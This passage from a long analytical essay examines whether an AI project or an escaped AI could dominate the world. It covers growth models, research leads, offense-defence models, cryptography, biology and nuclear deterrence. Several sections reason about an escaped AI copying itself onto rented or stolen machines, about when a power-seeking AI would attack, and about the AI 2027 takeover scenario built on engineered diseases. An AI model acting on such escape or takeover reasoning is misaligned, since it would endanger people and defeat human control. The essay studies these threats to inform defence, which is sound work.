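*r* = 1 + λ − β,

where λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that they get in one another's way, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Each doubling then takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a little under five months, the whole infinite series fits into about three years. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer and nothing explodes.

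The exponent also determines how a lead changes over time. In a simple case, a follower moves along the same curve as the leader, six months behind, and neither learns from the other. If growth is exponential, the leader stays ahead by a constant multiple. If *r* is below 1, the multiple shrinks towards 1. If *r* is 2, the multiple grows from 1.3 when the follower is two years from its runaway date to 7 when it is seven months away.

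Ord then shows that the runaway case is harder to reach than the equation suggests. AI systems improve in rounds, because people or AI systems must design, train and test each new version before it can help with the next. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and *A* cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however much each round adds. This limit doesn't apply in a 1985 toy example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, because the rounds keep getting shorter. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

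Real rounds of improvement probably have a minimum length. AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better ways of training a model take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate, and then level off near some ceiling. In that case, a leader that gets through the early phase first could be enormously far ahead for a while, but its rivals would catch up as it neared the ceiling.

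A few months of measurements could not confirm runaway growth. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. This is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the ability would never reach infinity in a finite time. He suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times.

Even without a runaway, AI could be dangerous if it simply made research ten times as fast, because each year would then bring a decade of progress.

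### What a lead is worth in chips

If the estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year is right, a lead of *m* months is roughly equivalent to having 6 to the power *m*/12 times the rivals' computing power. That is about 1.6 times for a three-month lead, 2.4 times for six months, and 6 times for a year.

The table shows the lead a project would need to match rivals that have more chips. The second row covers a project whose rivals have ten times its computing power. The third covers the hidden Chinese project in Plan A, which has 1.5 per cent of the world's chips.

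| Rivals' computing power compared with the project's | Lead needed at today's pace | Lead needed if progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 2 weeks |
| 10 times | 15 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 66 times | 28 months | 12 weeks |

If efficiency grows only threefold a year, every lead in the table has to be about 60 per cent longer.

The last column shows why people who expect AI to automate research worry about small leads. Suppose one project gets AI that makes its research ten times as fast, and its rivals get the same AI three months later. By then the project has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. That lead is equivalent to having 88 times the rivals' computing power, compared with 1.6 times for a three-month lead at the old pace.

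The example makes a project that is short of chips look more capable than it would be. The tenfold speed-up would come from running huge numbers of AI researchers and their experiments, both of which take computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies already spend most of their computing power on experiments. The first project to reach the last column will therefore probably have plenty of chips. It also couldn't stay there long, because sixfold annual growth at ten times the speed would multiply efficiency about 60 million times in a year, and something would surely run out first.

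The arithmetic also treats better thinking as if it were more thinking. A project with six times the efficiency can run six times as many copies of an AI, but a hundred ordinary chess players working together don't play as well as a grandmaster. If the leader's AI has ideas that its rivals' AIs would never have, running extra copies of the rivals' AIs might not make up for it, and the lead would be worth more than the table shows. Ord makes a similar point about the growth models. He thinks a model in which *A* is efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence, and is something like a lower bound on what could happen.

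The lead could also be worth less. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord says that even unlimited computing power might not make such systems excel at problems that have no clean check. Few problems in war and diplomacy have one, so an AI that was years ahead at programming might be only slightly ahead at predicting what a frightened government will do.

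### How far apart developers are now

The leading companies are close together. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark were all released between February and April 2026 and scored between 155 and 159. At that rate, the four-point gap is less than four months of progress. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro in June by one point, or less than a month of progress.

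In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lead in months. The first is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the second is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Because companies release models only every few weeks or months, a lead that looks large by the first measure can disappear within days if a rival's next model was nearly ready.

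More is known about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A state with enough chips can start from these models, so their lag limits how far behind it has to start. On average, they trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For the first part of 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or 8 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.

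Open models are further behind at hacking, which would matter more in a conflict than general ability. Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the open model GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged the same model "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. At the sixfold rate, a seven-month lag is equivalent to a little under a threefold gap in computing power, much smaller than the tenfold gap in the table.

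All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its Claude Mythos 5 because the company had not publicly released it. The agency's system would be missing for the same reason. The gaps between public models are therefore good evidence that companies that sell their models find it hard to stay ahead, but weaker evidence about a project that keeps its work secret.

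### What closes a lead and what opens one

Epoch AI describes three ways a developer with fewer chips can try to keep up: inventing better methods faster than the leader does, copying the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. Only the first can put it ahead. The other two help it catch up, which might make overtaking easier later.

Others can copy a leader's methods quickly, even when the leader publishes little. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Knowing that it could be done probably helped.

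People take methods with them when they change jobs, which can help the leading companies as well as their rivals. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, so the richer companies can hire the people who might have helped others catch up. They can also read whatever the poorer companies publish.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, loosely called distillation, helps the follower more than the leader. The follower asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

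Distilled models lose some of the original model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a difficult science test, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. A fourfold saving would be worth about nine months at the sixfold yearly rate.

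Theft could close a gap completely, since a thief who copies a trained model can run it without knowing how it was made. But the thief doesn't also get the chips or the staff to build the next version, so the gap soon starts to open again. Even stolen knowledge takes time to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans did.

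By stealing a model, the agency can save years of work and catch up with the company it robbed. To get ahead, it still has to improve the model faster than the company does, or keep the company from improving it. Theft therefore gives only limited support to the claim that the agency could defeat everyone.

Leaders can protect a lead by withholding their best models, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Concentrated computing power also helps them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, combined. Epoch AI expects leading companies to increasingly use their best AIs to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

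Automated research might also make secrets easier to keep. When thousands of engineers know how a model works, rivals can hire, bribe or befriend them. If AIs did all the research inside one data centre, very few people would know anything useful to rivals. Rivals could still try to hack the project, but it would have better AI to defend itself.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might not need to fight for dominance if its economy became larger than all the others put together and kept pulling away. Forethought, a research organisation, examines this route. Its starting point is that AI and robots could build more AI and robots, so growth might get faster and faster. (Most economists do not expect artificial general intelligence to speed up growth that much.)

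In its simplest model, with no trade or copying, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has produced

*Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

by time *t*, which is the runaway curve with *r* equal to 2. Suppose one country has 60 per cent of world output and everyone else has 40. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the rest has grown only two and a half times, and the larger one's share is 86 per cent. When it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent.

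The starting shares matter because the other countries can trade with one another and grow as a bloc. The United States now has about a quarter of world output, so on these assumptions the rest of the world would outgrow it. To outgrow them, it would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

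Forethought takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A superintelligent AI in California might teach a German firm to build self-replicating robots in Germany. The leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would tighten export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power could also do it, since it could use obedient AIs to run the government and block any trade it disliked.

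A single company would have much further to go. In Forethought's illustration, it starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. To overtake the world's $400 trillion, it would have to double this capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought originally estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after artificial general intelligence arrives. According to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible if the company's software has already improved rapidly.

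An economic lead may not last either. Once the leader approaches the limits of technology, its growth slows, and others can catch up unless it has taken something they can't get back. Forethought's main example is energy in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead permanently.

Outgrowing the world is a poor plan for the secret agency because it takes open trade or a huge industrial build-up at home, and other governments would see it coming. The plan suits rulers who have an obedient AI and a large economy, can wait, and expect nobody to attack them in the meantime.

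### What a state agency has and what it lacks

A government-backed agency can do things a company can't. It can go without customers for years. It can make leaking a crime, keep its models off the market so that nobody distils them, and ask spies to find out what companies know. It can also order companies in its own country to hand over their models and chips.

A state agency also has weaknesses. The best researchers already work for companies that pay junior staff around $350,000 a year, and many come from abroad, so ordinary security rules might exclude them. Because the agency sells nothing, it doesn't have millions of users to show it where its system fails. The companies also own most of the chips. The agency could acquire more, but a project big enough to lead the world is hard to hide, and a smaller secret one would probably begin far behind.

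Taking over its own country's developers would solve much of this, but the agency would lose its secrecy. Suppose all ten developers have equal computing power, attack and defence are evenly matched, and strength is proportional to efficiency times chips. On its own, the agency faces nine times its computing power and needs a lead of almost 15 months at today's pace. If it takes over three of the other nine developers, it has four shares against six and needs a lead of less than three months. Work by any careful developers it took over would then help the careless agency. This also assumes that the remaining six combine everything they have, which rival companies in several countries might not manage.

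An escaped AI would have the agency's best algorithms, since it is made of them, but it could lose the agency's chips as soon as its makers noticed and cut the power. If it had copied itself to rented or stolen machines, it might have a large lead in ability but very little computing power. To match opponents with 66 times its computing power, it would need a 28-month lead, like that of Plan A's hidden project, unless it could take more chips before they found it.

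## Whether attack beats defence

An escaped AI might need a 28-month lead if attack and defence are evenly matched, but eight months would be enough if one unit of attack could cancel 20 units of defence. Nobody can measure that ratio for the world as a whole, because stealing files, spreading a disease and sinking a submarine fleet are very different tasks. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful even within cyber conflict, and it is better to ask how AI will shift the balance.

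### Attack time and defence time

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure everything in time instead of strength. In their model, two power-seeking AIs appear one after the other. The first starts preparing an attack as soon as it can act on its own. The second does the same with a defence when its turn comes. An attack permanently disables an opponent that has no defence ready, and a finished defence stops every attack. So the first AI wins if

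attack time < lag + defence time.

The lag is how much later the second AI becomes able to act. The rule favours the attacker because the defender has to work faster to make up the lag. If an attack and a defence each take ten days, any lag means the defence finishes too late.

Since nobody knows the three times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve around an average. The table shows their two examples, with times assumed to be in days and standard deviations in brackets. A larger standard deviation means a more uncertain time.

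| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.3% |

In the first example, the second AI's defence is ready on day 63 on average, and the attack comes on day 6. The combined uncertainty is only about 3 days, so the defender has no realistic chance of closing the 57-day gap. In the second example, the defence is ready on day 18 and the attack comes on day 30. The combined uncertainty is a little over 4 days, so the attacker would need a result almost three standard deviations better than expected.

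The odds change quickly between these extremes. If the lag in the second example were 30 days instead of 15, the first AI would win about 75 per cent of the time.

The first AI wins whenever the lag alone is longer than the attack time, so exact figures aren't always necessary. In another of their examples, someone who expects a lag of months and an attack that takes days should be at least 92 per cent confident that the first AI will win. The leading developers are now a few months apart, so the result depends mainly on how long an attack would take.

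A few days might be enough to disable a rival's computers, but permanently disabling nine developers, along with their governments and armies, would surely take much longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that cybersecurity heavily influenced their model, and that a conflict between AIs and humanity would probably be more like a conventional war, which the model does not fit well.

The model also leaves out the time people have to strengthen their defences before any dangerous AI exists. Each day of that head start subtracts a day from the right-hand side of the inequality. In the first example, a head start of 57 days would give the defender an even chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest using this time to find and repair software flaws automatically, which would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to disempower people.

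### When an attack is worth the risk

An AI that could win might still hold back. Let *p* be its chance of success, and let *W*, *F* and *N* be the values it puts on winning, on failing and on not attacking. If it maximises expected value, it attacks when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*.

Suppose an AI values winning at 100 and not attacking at 60. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than not attacking, even a tiny chance of winning is enough for it to attack. If failure is worth 50, it attacks at any chance above 20 per cent. If failure is worth 0, it needs a chance above 60 per cent. Other AIs can lower the value of failure by threatening to retaliate against an attacker or stop trading with it.

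Rulers with an obedient AI have a country to lose, so this sort of threat could work on them. An escaped AI may expect its makers to find and delete it soon. It would then have little to lose by attacking, so it might attack even with a very small chance of success.

An AI might also not know whether it is first. Companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so the agency's AI could not be sure what those models can do. If it is second, its attack succeeds only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. It would also have no defence of its own, because it spent its effort on attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that this uncertainty makes each AI more likely to defend. Secrecy among the careful developers might therefore discourage an attack, although it also makes a treaty harder to verify.

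The two AIs could in principle strike a bargain and avoid the losses of a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a bargain would hold, because the leader could accept the weaker AI's concessions and still gain by attacking later. They accept that the leader might keep its word if it had a lot to gain from trade.

### Many defenders with the same weakness

To dominate the world, the agency's AI has to beat every rival that could resist it. It must divide its resources among them, which makes each attack slower, and a single failure prevents complete victory. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each of nine defenders, and the results are independent, it beats all nine 39 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance against each, it beats them all about once in 500 attempts.

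Those figures no longer hold if the defenders share a weakness. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that one flaw, present in all nine systems, lets the attacker defeat them all. Otherwise it has to defeat each one separately, with a 50 per cent chance each time. Its overall chance of success is then slightly above 30 per cent, and adding a hundred more defenders with the same flaw would not bring it below 30.

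The nine careful developers probably share weaknesses, since they copy one another's methods. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a more varied population of AIs would be harder to disable all at once, but they warn that variety could also make it harder to align all the AIs with the same method. A safety technique that every developer adopts protects against carelessness, but any flaw in it affects them all.

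### Why more effort can help attackers first

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders search for weaknesses, but this can still shift the balance between them. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates this with a border wall. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an attacker can walk round the end. Doubling the budget closes the gap, so the second half of the wall adds much more protection than the first.

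Their model of software works in a similar way. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them and the defender's is enough to find *D*, with neither number above *N*. The defender repairs whatever it finds. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws that the defender has missed. The table applies this to a system with ten flaws. The last column adds the chance that an attacker who finds as many flaws as the defender holds at least one that still works.

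| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, attacker's effort equal | Usable flaws, attacker's effort ten times as great | Chance of at least one, effort equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | Over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further effort on both sides leaves the attacker fewer that the defender has missed. A defender that finds every flaw is safe even from an attacker with ten times the resources.

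The last column is less comforting. The defender's position improves steadily after the midpoint if the attacker needs many flaws, but if one flaw is enough for a disaster, the defender gains little until it has found nearly all of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But companies release new software all the time, and AI now helps them write more of it. On the other hand, if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws. This would help the defender, who could then repair them.

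The pattern doesn't hold for every weapon. In a simple model of missile defence, if defenders fire two interceptors at every missile and each interceptor hits 90 per cent of the time, 1 missile in 100 gets through. An attack with 100 missiles then lands one hit on average and an attack with 1,000 lands ten, even though the defenders have also built ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could ever use enough interceptors to stop every missile, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think defence against swarms of small drones is more promising, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

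### Whether one victory would be enough

One argument that attack has the advantage is that the attacker can choose where to fight. If winning in a single domain, such as biology, is enough to take over the world or kill nearly everyone, then perfect defences in every other domain cannot make up for losing that one. If there are five such domains, and the defences in each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only 59 per cent.

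Several layers of defence improve the defender's odds considerably. If an attack must pass three independent layers and each fails one time in five, all three fail less than once in a hundred attempts. If five domains are each guarded like this, the chance that at least one is breached is about 4 per cent. These figures cover only the routes of attack that people have thought of, and a superintelligence might find others.

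The logic is sound, but it depends on whether success in any one domain is enough for victory. Shutting down every bank, for example, would be a catastrophe but not a takeover. The argument also needs a fixed definition of victory, because success in a domain may be enough to kill people but not to rule them.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

AI has become very good at finding flaws in software. According to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 95 per cent of a set of advanced offensive tasks, compared with about 2 per cent or less for standard models. GPT-5.6-Cyber also reportedly found more than 400 flaws in the cores of operating systems.

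Developers have not patched flaws as fast as they are found. According to Anthropic figures reported by Futurum Group, a serious flaw typically took about two weeks to patch, and developers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws at the time of the count. In the model with ten flaws, finding a flaw also repairs it. In practice, an attacker who had found the same 530 flaws could still have used the 455 that remained unpatched.

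Futurum Group also argues that defenders have no easy way to check whether they have succeeded. An attack on a program either works or fails, so a developer can train an AI on thousands of attempts with clear results. No comparable test proves that a system is secure. Ord's doubts about training on problems without a clean check also apply here, and suggest that AI will learn to hack systems faster than it learns to protect them.

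Defenders do have a time advantage, because the companies that own the most capable models want the flaws repaired. In an August 2026 letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, within months. They also saw a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had built up for years. This window is the head start in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

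Many organisations will not adopt new defensive technology in time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis to these slow adopters. A large software company may soon be able to find almost all the flaws in its own products, while a small hospital still runs software that nobody has updated for years. The balance could therefore favour defence at the company and attack at the hospital. An AI can attack the hospital to get money or computing power, but it can't take over the world by beating only the weakest organisations.

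Older evidence also suggests that people exaggerate the attacker's advantage. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center estimates that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges probably cost its makers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective. According to the brief, attackers look strong mainly because they have simple goals and defenders manage their systems badly. Physical sabotage is harder than theft because it requires detailed knowledge of particular machines. AI could make that knowledge much cheaper to acquire, so the cost comparison may already be out of date.

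Spending on defence can also change the balance. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that invests in finding and repairing flaws, and an attacker that then decides whether to continue. In the model, the attacker gives up if the defender invests enough. Investing that much is the defender's best policy if either finding or repairing flaws is cheap enough compared with the loss from an attack. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) likewise concludes that the overall advantage from AI cyber tools is "not predetermined" and depends partly on how people choose to develop and use them.

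### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the clearest example of a weakness that everyone might share. Many banks, armies and AI companies protect their data with the same few mathematical methods.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers using Claude found better attacks on two cryptographic methods in July 2026. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

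On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted a faster move to newer methods. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

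On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect the US standards agency NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

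This is a good result for defence, because two developers willing to report the problem found it and a replacement already existed. But defence can still be slow. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, and are now hurrying to finish in the first half of 2027. Even at that pace, two of the world's most capable technology companies have a defence time of up to about seven months. A ministry with thousands of old devices will probably need longer. New encryption also does not protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

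If the agency's AI had found the same weaknesses first, the agency would have had good reason to keep them secret. The two companies point out that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Two separate discoveries within months of each other suggest that a third developer with a similar model could also find such weaknesses, although the companies have not revealed whether they both found the same ones.

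Breaking widely used encryption could let a state read its rivals' secrets and perhaps impersonate their officials, which could speed up its other attacks. On its own, it would not give the state control of anyone's territory, and people could use couriers, paper codes and disconnected computers while they repaired the damage.

### Biology

An engineered disease is the strongest candidate for an attack that would be irreversible if it succeeded even once. It can spread without further help from whoever released it, and nobody could quickly vaccinate eight billion people.

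According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is still hard to tell how much practical obstacles hold people back. These findings concern how many people could attempt an attack, but they provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence could make a disease that nobody would survive.

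Better AI on the defenders' side may not be enough to stop an attack. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable AI for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker AI. The problem gets worse if the field nears a point where better AI adds little, because the careful developers' lead then no longer protects anyone.

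Much of the time needed for defence also goes into testing and manufacturing rather than thinking. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after trials and while factories were still increasing production. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days. Faster trials would have saved more, as would measures that work before anyone knows what the disease is, such as monitoring for unfamiliar infections, cleaning indoor air and stockpiling good masks.

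James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons for doubt about biological attack. Human genes vary and immune systems are complicated, so a disease that reliably hit only its intended victims would be hard to make. He also cites a review that found experts divided over whether anyone could design an effective pandemic disease. States also have reason to hold back, because their own people could fall ill and their enemies could retaliate.

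These restraints work best on rulers with an obedient AI. An escaped AI or a turned weapon can't catch a disease, and it would need people to keep its power stations running only until it had machines to do the work.

### Nuclear forces

A state that wanted to conquer others would have to neutralise their nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make this possible, for instance by finding even the quietest submarines. Others imagine an AI that designs a perfect missile shield. Either would leave other nuclear powers unable to threaten retaliation.

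Fearon argues that countermeasures would preserve deterrence. A disarming first strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. If the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance against each of ten submarines, its chance of sinking all ten would be only about 60 per cent, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. The attacker can't rehearse the operation, so its leaders would have little reason to trust an AI's estimate of the odds. The defender can also add decoys and randomise its submarines' routes.

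Treating each submarine's chance of survival as independent may overstate the defender's chances, since one new detection method might expose them all. The best protection against that is variety. Fearon mentions putting submarines in large inland lakes, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces, and hiding weapons on the seabed. Communications are another shared weakness, so he would disconnect command systems from outside networks and use printed random codes.

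The missile shield faces the problem that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. The retaliating state is the one firing missiles, so the attacker's advantage in missile warfare helps deterrence. That state could also use missiles that change course unpredictably. If the shield still worked, the state could send nuclear torpedoes into harbours or smuggle small bombs into the other country before any war began. Fearon thinks only something like mind control could prevent all of this.

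The argument is persuasive for states that have time to respond, but a surprise attack by a project that has kept its abilities secret would face only today's forces, without the extra decoys or seabed weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed in the short run, and that efforts to restore deterrence could bring dangers of their own. He doubts that many leaders would risk such a strike.

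Deterrence also assumes that the attacker has something to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that threaten the world on their own account, and they are the hardest case for his argument. A submarine captain can threaten Moscow or Washington, but an escaped AI with copies in twenty countries has no capital city to threaten. Destroying the data centres it runs on might mean bombing allies. An AI weapon that had turned on its makers and already controlled missiles could do terrible damage without first defeating anyone's deterrent.

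### Doing damage and taking control

Nuclear powers have been able to destroy one another's cities for decades, but this has not allowed any of them to rule the others. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon expects AI to add more ways of hurting a distant population without making it much easier to conquer a nuclear power.

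Conquest takes physical work, such as building weapons, holding ground and keeping the electricity on. Fearon points out that even a brilliantly designed drone swarm requires manufacturing and training before an army can use it. He also guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons make them easier to hit.

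An AI that could brainwash or blackmail another country's leaders would not have to fight its army, and Fearon says he doesn't know what anyone could do about it. He finds it fanciful that an AI could make huge majorities believe whatever it wanted, and thinks AI propaganda is more likely to leave people divided and distrustful. This would weaken a country without giving anyone control of it, though it might also weaken the country's response to a different kind of attack.

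Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule shows how much the difference between damage and control matters. Suppose the agency's AI is six months ahead, and its rivals would need another six months after catching up to prepare a defence. The AI then has twelve months to attack. An attack that aims only to cause enormous harm might take one month to prepare. Conquest might take three years of building robots and weapons, and the rivals' defences would be ready two years before it was finished.

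If AI made all this work ten times as fast for both sides, conquest would take less than four months, and the rivals would need less than three weeks to prepare their defence. But if the rivals were still six months behind, the conquest would be over before they started preparing.

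## Whether many friendly AIs could contain one bad one

An attacker with a six-month lead can win before its rivals start to prepare, but only if they put off preparing until they have caught up. The nine careful developers don't have to wait, because they already have capable AIs. They could use thousands of them to repair software, watch for unfamiliar diseases and look for AIs that have escaped. A bad AI that appeared later would be one among many, most of them working against it. This argument assumes for now that none of the defending AIs is misaligned or secretly helping the attacker.

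*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if such a defence could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, it would protect people both from a misaligned one and from one that obeyed a rogue state or a company trying to take over. Better alignment techniques can't protect people from both.

### A head start, a police force and a network of laboratories

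McGinnis wanted the American government to give friendly AI its head start by paying for the research. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, much as they do at the National Institutes of Health, and the programme would start small. His approach works only if friendly AI stays ahead. A small grant programme could not keep up with today's AI companies, so the head start would now have to come from those companies.

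Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's neural networks, expects that anyone who builds an evil AI will face larger and better-funded groups whose AIs specialise in stopping it, like a police force. This works only if attack isn't too much easier than defence. In the crude model with nine careful developers and one agency, all equally strong, the developers lose if one unit of attack cancels more than nine units of defence.

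Yoshua Bengio, another of those pioneers, has often debated the subject with LeCun. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he rejects the idea that good AIs would win because there are more good people. He argues that a few rogue AIs could choose whichever attack favours them most, such as a disease developed in secret, and strike first. He still thinks people should look for countermeasures. In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries that would build defensive AI under international oversight. If one laboratory lost control of its AI or fell into the wrong hands, the others could respond. Governments would have to pay for AI close to the best in the world and keep sharing it with one another.

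In his 2025 essay "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith proposes using AI to speed up safety work, including alignment research, risk assessment and the enforcement of limits on AI. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AIs are capable enough to help enormously but can't yet overpower people who use the countermeasures available to them. The plan works only if this period lasts long enough and developers use it for safety as well as for building stronger AI. A reckless agency could end the period for everyone by building an AI that can overpower people despite those countermeasures.

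Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, an approach he calls defensive acceleration. His examples in Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, range from better fortifications and satellite internet to new ways of making vaccines. The plan depends on nobody making a sudden leap. He describes the worst case as a discovery, such as nanotechnology or a hundredfold gain in computing power, that lets whoever finds it make all the other discoveries first.

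### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Kokotajlo and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen diseases that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors.

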